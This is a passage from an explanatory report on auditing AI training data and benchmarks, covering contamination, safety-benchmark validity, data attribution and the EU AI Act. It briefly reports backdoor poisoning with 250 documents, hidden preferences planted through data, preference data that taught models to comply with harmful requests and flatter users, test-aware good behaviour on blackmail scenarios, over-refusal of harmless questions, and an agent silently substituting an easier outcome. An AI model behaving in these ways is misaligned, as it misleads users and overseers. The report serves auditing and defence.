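A model that answers 60% of new questions correctly and has memorised a quarter of the test will score 70%, ranking above a model that has seen none of the questions and answers 68% correctly. Real effects are harder to calculate, because a model may not memorise a question it has seen only once. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that larger models' scores are more sensitive to leaked questions, and that altered or partly masked copies of questions can raise scores almost as much as exact copies.

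The most direct way to detect a leak is to check whether the model can reproduce the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave pretrained models a few test examples and let them continue the text. Some then produced other examples from the same test, with answers. The recently released ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA with their answers. If it can recall all those solutions when tested on HumanEval, only the remaining 4% of the problems measure its programming skill.

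Another way to check for memorisation is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject doesn't help much, because many wrong options would fit, so a model that reproduces the hidden one has probably seen the question before. Testers can also write new questions or change the names and numbers in old ones. If the score drops sharply, the model probably memorised the test or was trained too narrowly for it, though the new questions may be harder.

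None of these methods can rule out that test data leaked into a model's training. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a 55-study review that found no method reliable for every kind of leak, stage of training and level of access to the model. Leaks are especially hard to detect after reinforcement learning, which can erase the statistical traces that some methods rely on.

Test material that leaks into training data can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge, but familiar scenarios make it look better behaved on a test of conduct, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 took blackmail tests that resembled its training.

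### What a safety benchmark measures

A model can score well on unseen questions and still be unsafe, because the benchmark may measure something other than safety. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model can improve its score by becoming less inclined to repeat popular errors, or just by learning more facts. Learning more facts makes accidental falsehoods less likely, but it is not evidence that the model would refuse to deceive someone on request.

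A test of discriminant validity can help separate safety from general ability. Suppose that across many models, the safety score is typically 20 plus 0.7 times the general ability score. A developer's new model scores 80 on ability and 77 on safety, up from 60 and 62 for its previous model. The developer could announce a 15-point improvement in safety, but 14 of those points would be expected from the gain in ability.

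This calculation cannot prove that the benchmark mainly measures ability, because ability and safety may actually rise together. A more capable model may be better at identifying why a request is dangerous, and the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. A more convincing experiment would change how readily one model causes harm, for example by fine-tuning away its refusals, while leaving its knowledge mostly intact. If the safety score hardly changes, the benchmark mainly measures ability.

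A model can also appear safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. A weak model that attempts to write malware and fails does as little damage in a test as a strong model that refuses, but the weak one may become dangerous after an upgrade. Testers should therefore record whether a model attempted the task as well as whether it succeeded. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only dangerous requests, so the benchmark should also include harmless requests that resemble them.

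Two benchmarks that are said to measure the same thing may give different results. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) studied tests of one narrow skill, working out which person or thing a word such as "he" refers to. Different tests ranked the same models differently, and their designers did not agree on what the skill includes. Models with good scores often failed after slight changes to the test. People disagree at least as much about what "safe" means, so a good result on one safety benchmark may not carry over to another. The models fine-tuned on insecure code, for example, would pass some safety tests and fail others.

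### One right answer and sixteen

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, which can hide how unreliable it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. At least three out of four people had solved the original question in each family. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right all 16 times if asked each of a family's four questions four times.

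| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, although all five got at least one answer right in every family. Small differences on a single try became large over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on 16. A few of those points come from refusals of harmless questions, which the researchers counted as failures.

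If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. It does much better because it gets a few questions wrong almost every time and the rest right almost every time. GPT-6 Luna's answers to the same question vary much more. Across all models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model always gets wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes gets wrong.

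These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Each person also answered only once, so nobody knows how they would do on 16 tries. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, where extra reasoning helped little. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the stricter score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol tasks but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

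A safety test that tries each request only once can't distinguish random failures from failures that depend on wording. Suppose two chatbots each refuse 99% of dangerous requests, so both score 99% on such a test. The first fails at random, on average once in every 100 tries, so someone who sends it the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. The second always refuses 99 out of 100 wordings and always answers the other one. Repeating a refused wording doesn't help, but anyone who finds the one that works can reuse and share it. To tell the two chatbots apart, testers have to repeat each request and also reword it.

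A test with too few trials can also miss rare failures. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row. A perfect score on that test is good evidence against failure rates well above 1%, but not against a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 dangerous requests a day would answer about 100 of them.

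## Auditing data and outcome measures

A failed test shows that a model has a problem but seldom reveals the cause. To find it, an auditor has to examine the choices behind the data and the outcome measure, preferably in the order the developers made them, because an early fault can make later checks look reassuring, as happened with the hospital model's accurate cost predictions.

### The order of an audit

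| Question | Evidence to ask for | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developers mean to measure? | A written statement of the intended outcome, the labels they rejected, and an independent measurement for some cases | A poor proxy, such as cost for need |
| Where did the data come from? | The source, dates and selection rules for each file, and the name of any model that wrote part of it | Missing groups, selective labels, leakage, poisoning |
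| What did they remove or change? | An untouched copy of the raw data, the cleaning code, and the number of records in each group before and after every operation | Deleted or wrongly merged people, filled gaps that give away the answer |
| How did they make the labels? | Every version of the instructions, each labeller's separate answers, and fresh labels for a random sample | Shared misunderstandings, lost minority views |
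| How do results differ by group? | Counts of each kind of mistake in each group, with margins of error | Failures that an average hides |

The independent measurement can be small, because blood tests for some of the patients can reveal a fault that a million more bills would not. The auditor needs this measurement again for the last question, because a count of mistakes made by comparing predictions with a faulty label will have the same fault. It is also best to compare candidate labels at the start, while the label is still easy to change.

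Counts by group matter because a small overall loss can include a large loss from one group. Suppose a dataset starts with 10,000 people, 1,000 of them from group B, and deleting incomplete records leaves 8,600, of whom 500 are from group B. A log of totals would show a 14% loss but not that half of group B had been removed. If the log shows a cleaning decision that had a reasonable alternative, the auditor can rerun the project with that alternative, as in a multiverse analysis.

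Annotators who relabel data should work from the written instructions without seeing the original labels. If they agree with one another but not with the original labellers, the two groups probably read the instructions differently.

### Datasheets, cards and provenance

Much of the evidence for an audit should already exist in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the best-known format, the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021 and modelled on the sheets supplied with electronic components. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose, contents, suitable uses and maintainer, and how its creators collected, cleaned and labelled it. Model cards document models in a similar way, and data cards serve teams that share data. A datasheet should also explain cleaning choices, such as why a team filled gaps with the most common value instead of deleting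 records, so that later users do not have to infer the reasons from the files.

Machine-readable formats such as Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, put information about a dataset in fixed fields, so software can check it more easily than ordinary prose. For example, a program can reject a dataset with no stated licence or find every dataset that draws on a certain website, though it cannot tell whether the entries are true.

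Many datasets have little or no documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets hosted in March 2023 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Only 30.9% had a documentation page, called a dataset card, with anything in it. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the text.

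Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, looked for specific facts on the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four platforms.

| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Earlier uses and their results | 95% |
| How people collected the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling procedures | 39% |
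| When people collected the data | 19% |
| Consent (datasets about people only) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Corrections of known errors | 0% |

Some of the missing facts may be in research papers, which Rondina and colleagues did not examine because they wanted to know what a person downloading the data would see. The platforms' forms seem to strongly affect what gets documented. For example, information about missing values was present for all 25 datasets from OpenML and none of those from Hugging Face.

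Both surveys used data from 2023 or earlier, but more recent work describes similar gaps in model cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% of 100 cards covered the model's architecture and test measures, but only about 60% mentioned uses outside the model's intended scope.

There is less evidence on whether anyone uses the documentation. Datasets with cards accounted for 95% of downloads in the study by Yang and colleagues, but people may write cards for datasets that are already popular, and a download doesn't show that anyone read the card. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research that found these documents often lack a clear purpose and that organisations give staff little incentive to write them.

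Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6* recommends recording where data originated, how developers collected it and what they did to it, partly so that outsiders can audit it. Developers can add to this provenance record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single letter. If a model that wrote training data later turns out to be misaligned, the developer can use these records to find every dataset containing its output. A hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, so it does not protect against data that was bad from the start.

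### How many examples to check

Auditors have to read some of the data. If a share p of the examples is faulty, the chance that n random examples contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who reads 300 random documents and finds no fault can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the collection is faulty. In a collection of a billion documents, up to about 10 million could still be faulty.

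| Random documents read, with no fault found | Upper limit on the fault rate | Faulty documents possible in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 12 million | 0.000025% | 250 |

The last row matters because 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A reviewer would have to read 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. At a minute per document, that would take about 100 years of full-time work.

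The rule also assumes that readers recognise every fault. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they cannot recognise the fault at all, as with the number lists that passed on a preference for owls, a clean sample is no evidence that the fault is rare or absent.

Small groups need separate samples. If a group makes up 1% of a dataset, a random sample of 3,000 records will contain about 30 from that group, and finding no faults in those 30 only shows that the group's fault rate is probably below 10%. A separate sample of 300 records from the group, also with no faults, would lower that limit to 1%.

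An auditor who wants to find faults, and not just estimate how common they are, should look where they are likely. Suppose 1,000 documents in a billion are hazardous, and a classifier flags a million documents that include 900 of the hazardous ones. Reading about 3,300 of the flagged documents gives a 95% chance of finding a hazard, while a random search would require reading about 3 million documents for the same chance. Confident learning applies the same approach to labels by ranking those most likely to be wrong. But reading only flagged documents would miss the 100 hazardous ones that the classifier did not flag, so an audit also needs a random sample of the unflagged ones.

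### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a particular model behavior. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes a separate training run for every example.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique to estimate the result without retraining. Write g for the gradient of the loss on a training example and t for the gradient of the loss on a test case. With n training examples, removing the example changes the loss on the test case by about

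(1/n) × tᵀ H⁻¹ g.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly, so a single example can move them a long way. The result is positive if the training example helped the model with this case and negative if it hurt.

For example, suppose a model predicts 10 nurse visits for every patient because that is the average of its 100 training labels, one of which is 60 because of a typing error. If the loss is half the squared difference, H is 1. For a patient who needs 5 visits, t is 10 − 5 = 5, and for the wrong label g is 10 − 60 = −50. The formula predicts that removing the label will change this patient's loss by 5 × (−50)/100 = −2.5. Retraining without the label lowers the prediction to 9.49 and the patient's loss by 2.40.

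Koh and Liang found a similarly close match for a simple model that reads handwritten digits. The derivation assumes that the loss is convex and that training reached its minimum, neither of which is usually true of large neural networks. The method can also miss the effect of a group of examples. Removing one of ten near-copies may barely change the model, even when removing all ten would change it noticeably.

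The Hessian is also too large to calculate for a language model. With a billion parameters, it has a billion times a billion entries. The approximation that needs the least compute leaves out the Hessian and checks whether the two gradients point in similar directions. Others, such as K-FAC, approximate the Hessian with much smaller matrices for each layer of the network.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations of training-data influence on small language models. They trained each model with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact, to check which behaviour depended on them. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained it. The figure was at most 30% for another construction, where an ordinary word search did much better, and at most 35% for facts. Many of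 the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, such as ones that mentioned Paris but not France when the fact was that Paris is the capital of France. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods.

### Attribution as a search for unsafe data

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution can find unsafe training data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and gave each method other unsafe examples to trace. They also made the task more realistic by adding examples in which the assistant safely refuses a dangerous request. The table gives average scores, where 1 means a method ranked every unsafe example above all the others. The first three rows are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

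| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, an attribution method based on gradients | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The methods in the first three rows often confused unsafe answers with refusals, which can follow the same dangerous request. A developer who deleted the examples these methods ranked highest would also delete some examples that teach the model to refuse. The classifiers' results hardly changed, so they are the better tool when the developer can describe unsafe data in advance. Attribution still has some value, since removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made the model safer in a retraining experiment.

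Attribution is more useful when harmful data doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a training example in which a user asks for a hateful monologue set in an alternate reality, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and complies. Two gradient-based methods ranked it as the most influential example for many queries, but a similarity search did not find it. The researchers looked specifically for such cases, so this example doesn't show how common they are.

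Different training data attribution methods can trace the same model behavior to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. An auditor can guard against this by stating which methods they will use before seeing any results.

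### Predicting what preference data will teach

Attribution usually starts after a model has misbehaved. In June 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, published a method for predicting what a preference dataset will teach before anyone trains on it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the main version:

1. Run each preferred and rejected answer through the model as it is before preference training. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable concept, such as refusing.
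2. Combine features that tend to be active together.
3. Group the pairs of answers by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which one was preferred.
4. In each group, measure how much more often a concept appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset.
5. Rank the results, keeping only those that point the same way in both halves of the data.

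Suppose refusals make up 20% of the preferred answers about weapons and 60% of the rejected ones, but 5% of both preferred and rejected answers on other topics. The difference is −40 percentage points, so the method predicts that the model will refuse less often when asked about weapons. The subtraction in step 4 matters because preferred answers may contain more of nearly every concept just by being longer.

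The researchers tested the method on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo 3 models. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed after training (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so the method may be less accurate for prompts unlike those in the dataset.

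Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes preference data that taught models some behaviors its creators probably did not want. In some pairs, the preferred answer goes along with a harmful request because it is framed as fiction. After training, the models complied with harmful requests more often. They also gave more links, almost all invented, to resources on sensitive subjects, and praised users for nonsensical theories of physics. Scores on general tests of flattery barely changed, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the praise for nonsensical physics. Another group of examples taught the model to write stories about characters whose flatulence kills fish, a behavior few developers would think to test for.

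Finding a problem was easier than correcting it. The most successful remedy lowers the reward when an answer shows the unwanted concept. It increased refusals of harmful requests in models of several sizes while keeping much of the gain in general ability. For the narrower problems, Bhalla and colleagues found a statistically reliable improvement only for invented links. Goodfire is building the method into a product it sells, so replication by others would be valuable.

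*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation and no sparse autoencoder. Before fine-tuning a model, the researchers average its internal activity over the training examples, add this average to its activity while it answers test questions, and see how its answers change. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. On data with hidden preferences that keyword searches and GPT-4o had failed to detect, the method predicted that one model would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time, up from 13.4%, and the figure after training was 30%. It was much less accurate for Ronald Reagan, predicting 22% when the result was 98.4%. It also predicted a rise in the preference for New York, which instead fell sharply. The researchers reported the best result from a range of settings. An auditor using the method also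 has to know which preference to ask about.

### Audits by developers and by outsiders

Developers can see the raw data and the cleaning code, question the labellers and retrain a model without the suspect examples. But they decide what to look for and what to publish, and they have a product to sell. Outsiders are more independent and sometimes have a better measurement of the intended outcome. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis model without its training data because they had their own patients' records. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the label used to train the hospital model, so they could trace the disparity to its cause.

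Outsiders seldom have that much access to a generative model. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes Olmo, explains that Goodfire needed more than the finished model. It used the individual preference pairs, versions of the model saved between training stages, the training recipes and the standard tests, all of which are public. In another project, Goodfire ranked preference examples for the earlier OLMo 2 by how strongly they were linked to a harmful behaviour, then retrained the model with the top 30,000 removed or their preferences reversed. Only the developer could run such an experiment on most commercial chatbots.

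Unless the law requires disclosure, the developer decides how much of the training data outsiders can see. A partial solution is to let them check a sample: the developer publishes a hash of every document, an auditor then picks documents at random, and reviewers read them on the developer's premises. The hashes prevent the developer from swapping in cleaner documents after learning which ones were picked, but they don't prove that the model was trained on this collection.

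An auditor can learn some things from a model without seeing its training data. Anyone who can send it questions can measure its mistakes, or change a name in otherwise identical requests and see whether the answer changes. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that text was almost certainly in its training data, but failure to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that it was absent. Someone with the parameters can also examine the model's internal activity, or fine-tune it to see how quickly a missing skill returns. All these checks may miss a backdoor if nobody tries the input that triggers it.

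An auditor can't tell from the model alone whether its training labels were right. If the model gives patients in group B lower risk scores than patients in group A with the same symptoms, group B may be healthier, or its records may understate how ill its members are. The same records would produce the same model in either case, so the auditor needs a new measurement of the patients' health.

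## Data scientists, their employers and the law

A new measurement of patients' health costs money, and the data scientists who might ask for one seldom control the budget. Data scientists, managers, clients and labellers all make choices that can cause harm, sometimes without anyone noticing.

### Who makes each choice

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists three main decisions at the start of a project: what to predict, which inputs to use, and which people or cases the prediction covers. Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha write in *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (2022) that subject experts mainly define the problem, while AI experts mainly decide how to improve the model. The table shows a typical division of the work.

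| Choice | Who usually makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Managers or clients | A health system wants to save money, or to help its sickest patients |
| Label | Managers, analysts and data scientists together | A company settles on a credit score above 500 |
| Cleaning | Data scientists, often by accepting a default in their software | A program fills every gap with the average |
| Borderline labels | Labellers and the firms that employ them | Trained labellers agree on rules that nobody writes down |
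| Cut-off | The organisation that uses the model | A health system enrols patients above the 97th percentile |
| Release | Executives | OpenAI releases an update despite its testers' doubts |

Choices that nobody notices are the hardest to correct. A team that builds a model from insurance claims leaves out uninsured people without deciding to. If the team uses its software's default method for filling in missing values, it relies on a choice made by someone at a software company who never saw the data.

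### From a business aim to a credit score

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how one company arrived at a label. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce business. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collects the details of people who need a car loan but have a poor or limited credit history, and sells these details, called leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

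1. The business team disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers have different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan.
2. The data scientists looked for records of dealers' past decisions and found too few. Dealers had little reason to share them.
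3. The analysts turned to credit scores, which strongly affect dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. The task became predicting the range for everyone else.
4. The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped, such as 476–525 and 451–500. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team reduced the task to predicting which side of 500 someone was on.
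5. Many people were in the 476–525 range, which includes both sides. For them, the models did little better than a coin toss. Free tax data did not help, and the team decided against buying commercial credit data, which it could not test before paying. Two months later, the company stopped the project.

By then, a score above 500 was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for the quality of a lead. Each step was a reasonable response to missing data, but together the steps changed who would benefit. Matching gives most people a chance with some dealer, though it repeats the dealers' existing preferences. A cut-off at 500 excludes everyone below it, including people some dealers would have financed, but it might lead dealers to consider applicants they used to overlook.

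The team never explicitly discussed which version was fairer, and Passi and Barocas do not think the answer is obvious. They conclude that business needs, the available data and its cost shaped the label far more than the practitioners' own values did. They report similar dynamics in other projects at the company, but chose this one because the negotiation was especially visible.

Better data cannot correct a harmful aim. Passi and Barocas give the example of American universities that predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. Suppose tuition is $20,000 a year. A university can give one poor student a full scholarship, or divide the money into four discounts of $5,000 for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four each pay $15,000 a year, which comes to $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model would only make this strategy more profitable.

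### Interviews about data cascades

The best-known study of data work in practice is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), for which Google researchers interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and landslide detection. Of these, 23 were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States, and 14 were in Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and Ghana.

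The researchers define a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm later. They found that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. The table shows how many reported each of four causes.

| Cause | All | India | East and West Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing conditions in the physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
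| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Problems of the first kind arise when developers train a model on clean data and then use it in messier conditions. Models for eye disease failed on images with specks of dust, and systems for detecting traffic violations failed when the weather moved a camera slightly. These faults could take two or three years to appear, and they almost always appeared after release.

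A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but lacked knowledge of the subject. Patrollers told the team that the predictions were wrong, and most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Acting on the predictions could have concentrated patrols in some areas and driven poaching to others.

The people who record the data face conflicting rewards and often gain nothing from doing it well. One community health worker in India stopped making an effort because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month either way. In an American wildlife project, field partners forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes and the data was useless.

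A robotics team lost four months of medical data to poor documentation after collaborators changed the format without understanding the context. An aquaculture team's field notes recorded even the time of a lunch break, which helped the team trace a fault and save a large dataset.

The 92% figure counts people, many of whom had worked on several projects, so it is not the share of AI projects that go wrong. The researchers found the interviewees partly through professional networks and referrals. The interviewees described their own experience, and the researchers could not watch them work because of the pandemic. The regional differences rest on small numbers. Conflicting rewards, for example, affected 8 of 14 people in the African countries and 2 of 16 in the United States. The interviews took place in 2020 and predate the current methods of training chatbots.

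Sambasivan and colleagues think that many cascades were avoidable. That is plausible, but the study did not compare these projects with similar ones that took more care, so it cannot show how many cascades better practices would have prevented.

Other research supports the general pattern more than the exact figures. Jarrahi and colleagues also write that data work depends mostly on individual initiative and gets little credit, but they rely partly on the same interviews. Guerdan and colleagues did not count cascades, but they found independently that data scientists accept imperfect labels to save effort or money.

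### Skill, incentives and authority

One possible remedy is better training and stronger professional ethics. Timpone and Yang (2025), in *AI, Humans, and Data Science*, rely heavily on experienced data scientists to spot errors, question biased data and apply ethical guidelines. The interviews suggest that training could be better. Courses mostly used small, clean datasets, so graduates had not learned to plan data collection or train labellers. In the few projects that trained the people collecting data, practitioners reported that quality improved.

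The other view is that incentives, authority and access to experts matter more. Sambasivan and colleagues found that practitioners knew data quality was important and felt a strong moral commitment to the people their systems affected, yet nearly all had experienced a cascade. Practitioners could get publications and jobs by working on models, but improvements to data were hard to track or reward. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for good data. The researchers want employers to count data work in promotions, conferences to require dataset documentation, and teams to involve subject experts throughout a project and share credit with them.

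Two cases in this report support the second view, because more skill would probably have changed little in either. CarCorp's data scientists knew they needed data on dealers' decisions and asked the business team to collect it, but they could not make dealers share it. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, but the company gave more weight to other results.

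The interviews may overstate the case for this view, since people explaining a failure may blame their circumstances more readily than their own mistakes. Incentives can also backfire. Some field workers invented data when they earned nothing extra for collecting it or were paid per task, and high payments sometimes led people to collect too many cases of one kind. People could also exploit a bonus for data quality.

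Neither study tested a remedy, so it is unclear from this evidence how much each would help. A data scientist needs the skill to notice a fault and the authority to act on it. An employer that invests only in training may end up with staff who can identify a problem but lack the authority to delay a release.

### AI agents in data work

Timpone and Yang divide a data science project into planning, execution and using the results. Given a request in ordinary language, AI agents can do much of the execution, including loading and preparing data, building models and displaying results. Timpone and Yang recommend that people and AI work together, with people leading wherever a decision is uncertain or ambiguous. They warn against push-button automation, because easier statistical software once let researchers run analyses they did not fully understand. Their paper is a conceptual argument, not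 an experiment. Yang works at Google DeepMind.

With automation, some of the checks described earlier take much less staff time. An agent can train the same model on three candidate labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, or rerun a project with different cleaning decisions. This makes lack of time a weaker excuse for testing only one version.

An AI agent preparing a dataset can make many choices that nobody reviews. Suppose the work takes 40 small decisions and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently. The chance that all 40 are right is about 45%. A person with the same accuracy would do no better, but might remember which decisions were doubtful and mention them to a colleague. An agent should therefore log each decision and the reason for it, and a person or a different model should review the log.

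Managers can also use agents to build models without involving a data scientist. At CarCorp, data scientists told the business team that it had too few dealer decisions to predict them. A good agent would report the same problem, but a worse one might switch to an outcome with more data without saying so, and deliver a model that works but predicts the wrong outcome.

Agents can advise on any part of a project, but some judgements remain with people for reasons that greater ability does not remove:

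- People have to decide which outcome matters and how to weigh one kind of mistake against another, because the answer depends on their values.
- The data cannot show why poor applicants left their incomes blank, so somebody has to ask them or the staff who collected the forms.
- An independent measurement may require new contact with the world, such as a blood test.
- Someone must have the authority to stop a project and must answer for the decision to continue.

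Timpone and Yang note that automation may affect entry-level jobs in particular. Beginners who no longer clean data may have fewer chances to learn what faulty data looks like, which would leave fewer people able to check an agent's work.

### Data quality under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on organisations, not on individual data scientists. Article 10, which covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, applies to the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, but a chatbot is not automatically high-risk.

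Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of Article 10. Several of the article's requirements correspond closely to faults described earlier.

| What the provider must do | Fault this could reveal |
|---|---|
| State its assumptions about what the data measure and represent | A model that uses cost as a proxy for need |
| Account for where data came from and, if personal, why it was first collected | Billing codes reused to identify disease |
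| Manage labelling, cleaning and aggregation properly | Deleted groups and inconsistent labels |
| Examine possible bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs | Predictions that decide where police find crime |
| Identify gaps in the data and ways to address them | Unknown outcomes for refused applicants |
| Use data suited to the people and place in question | An X-ray model that fails at another hospital |

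The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. However, Article 10 does not expressly require a provider to check its assumptions against an independent measurement. A company could state that cost represents need without testing this, although a proper examination of bias should expose the problem.

None of these requirements is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

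Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that releases a hiring model in November 2027 and does not change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments only delayed them. The delay leaves people assessed with these systems in areas such as hiring and credit without the protection of Article 10 for another 16 months.

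Companies also have little official guidance on what counts as "sufficiently representative". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

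A new Article 4a makes it easier to check for bias. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive personal data, such as data on race or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access, record their reasons and delete the data afterwards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models, without requiring them to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, so companies can prepare for Article 10. But they must not pass the data to other parties, which makes it hard to share with an outside auditor under this article.

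The same amendments weakened the Act's duty on staff skills. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. There is therefore even less reason to treat staff training as a substitute for checks on the system itself.

Since 2 December 2026, a new prohibition has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies if generating such material is a system's purpose, or if the system foreseeably does so and lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation lists data cleaning as a possible safeguard, along with training models to refuse and filtering their outputs. The experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, which covered broader categories of unsafe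 images, suggest that developers should not rely on cleaning alone.

### Public summaries of training data

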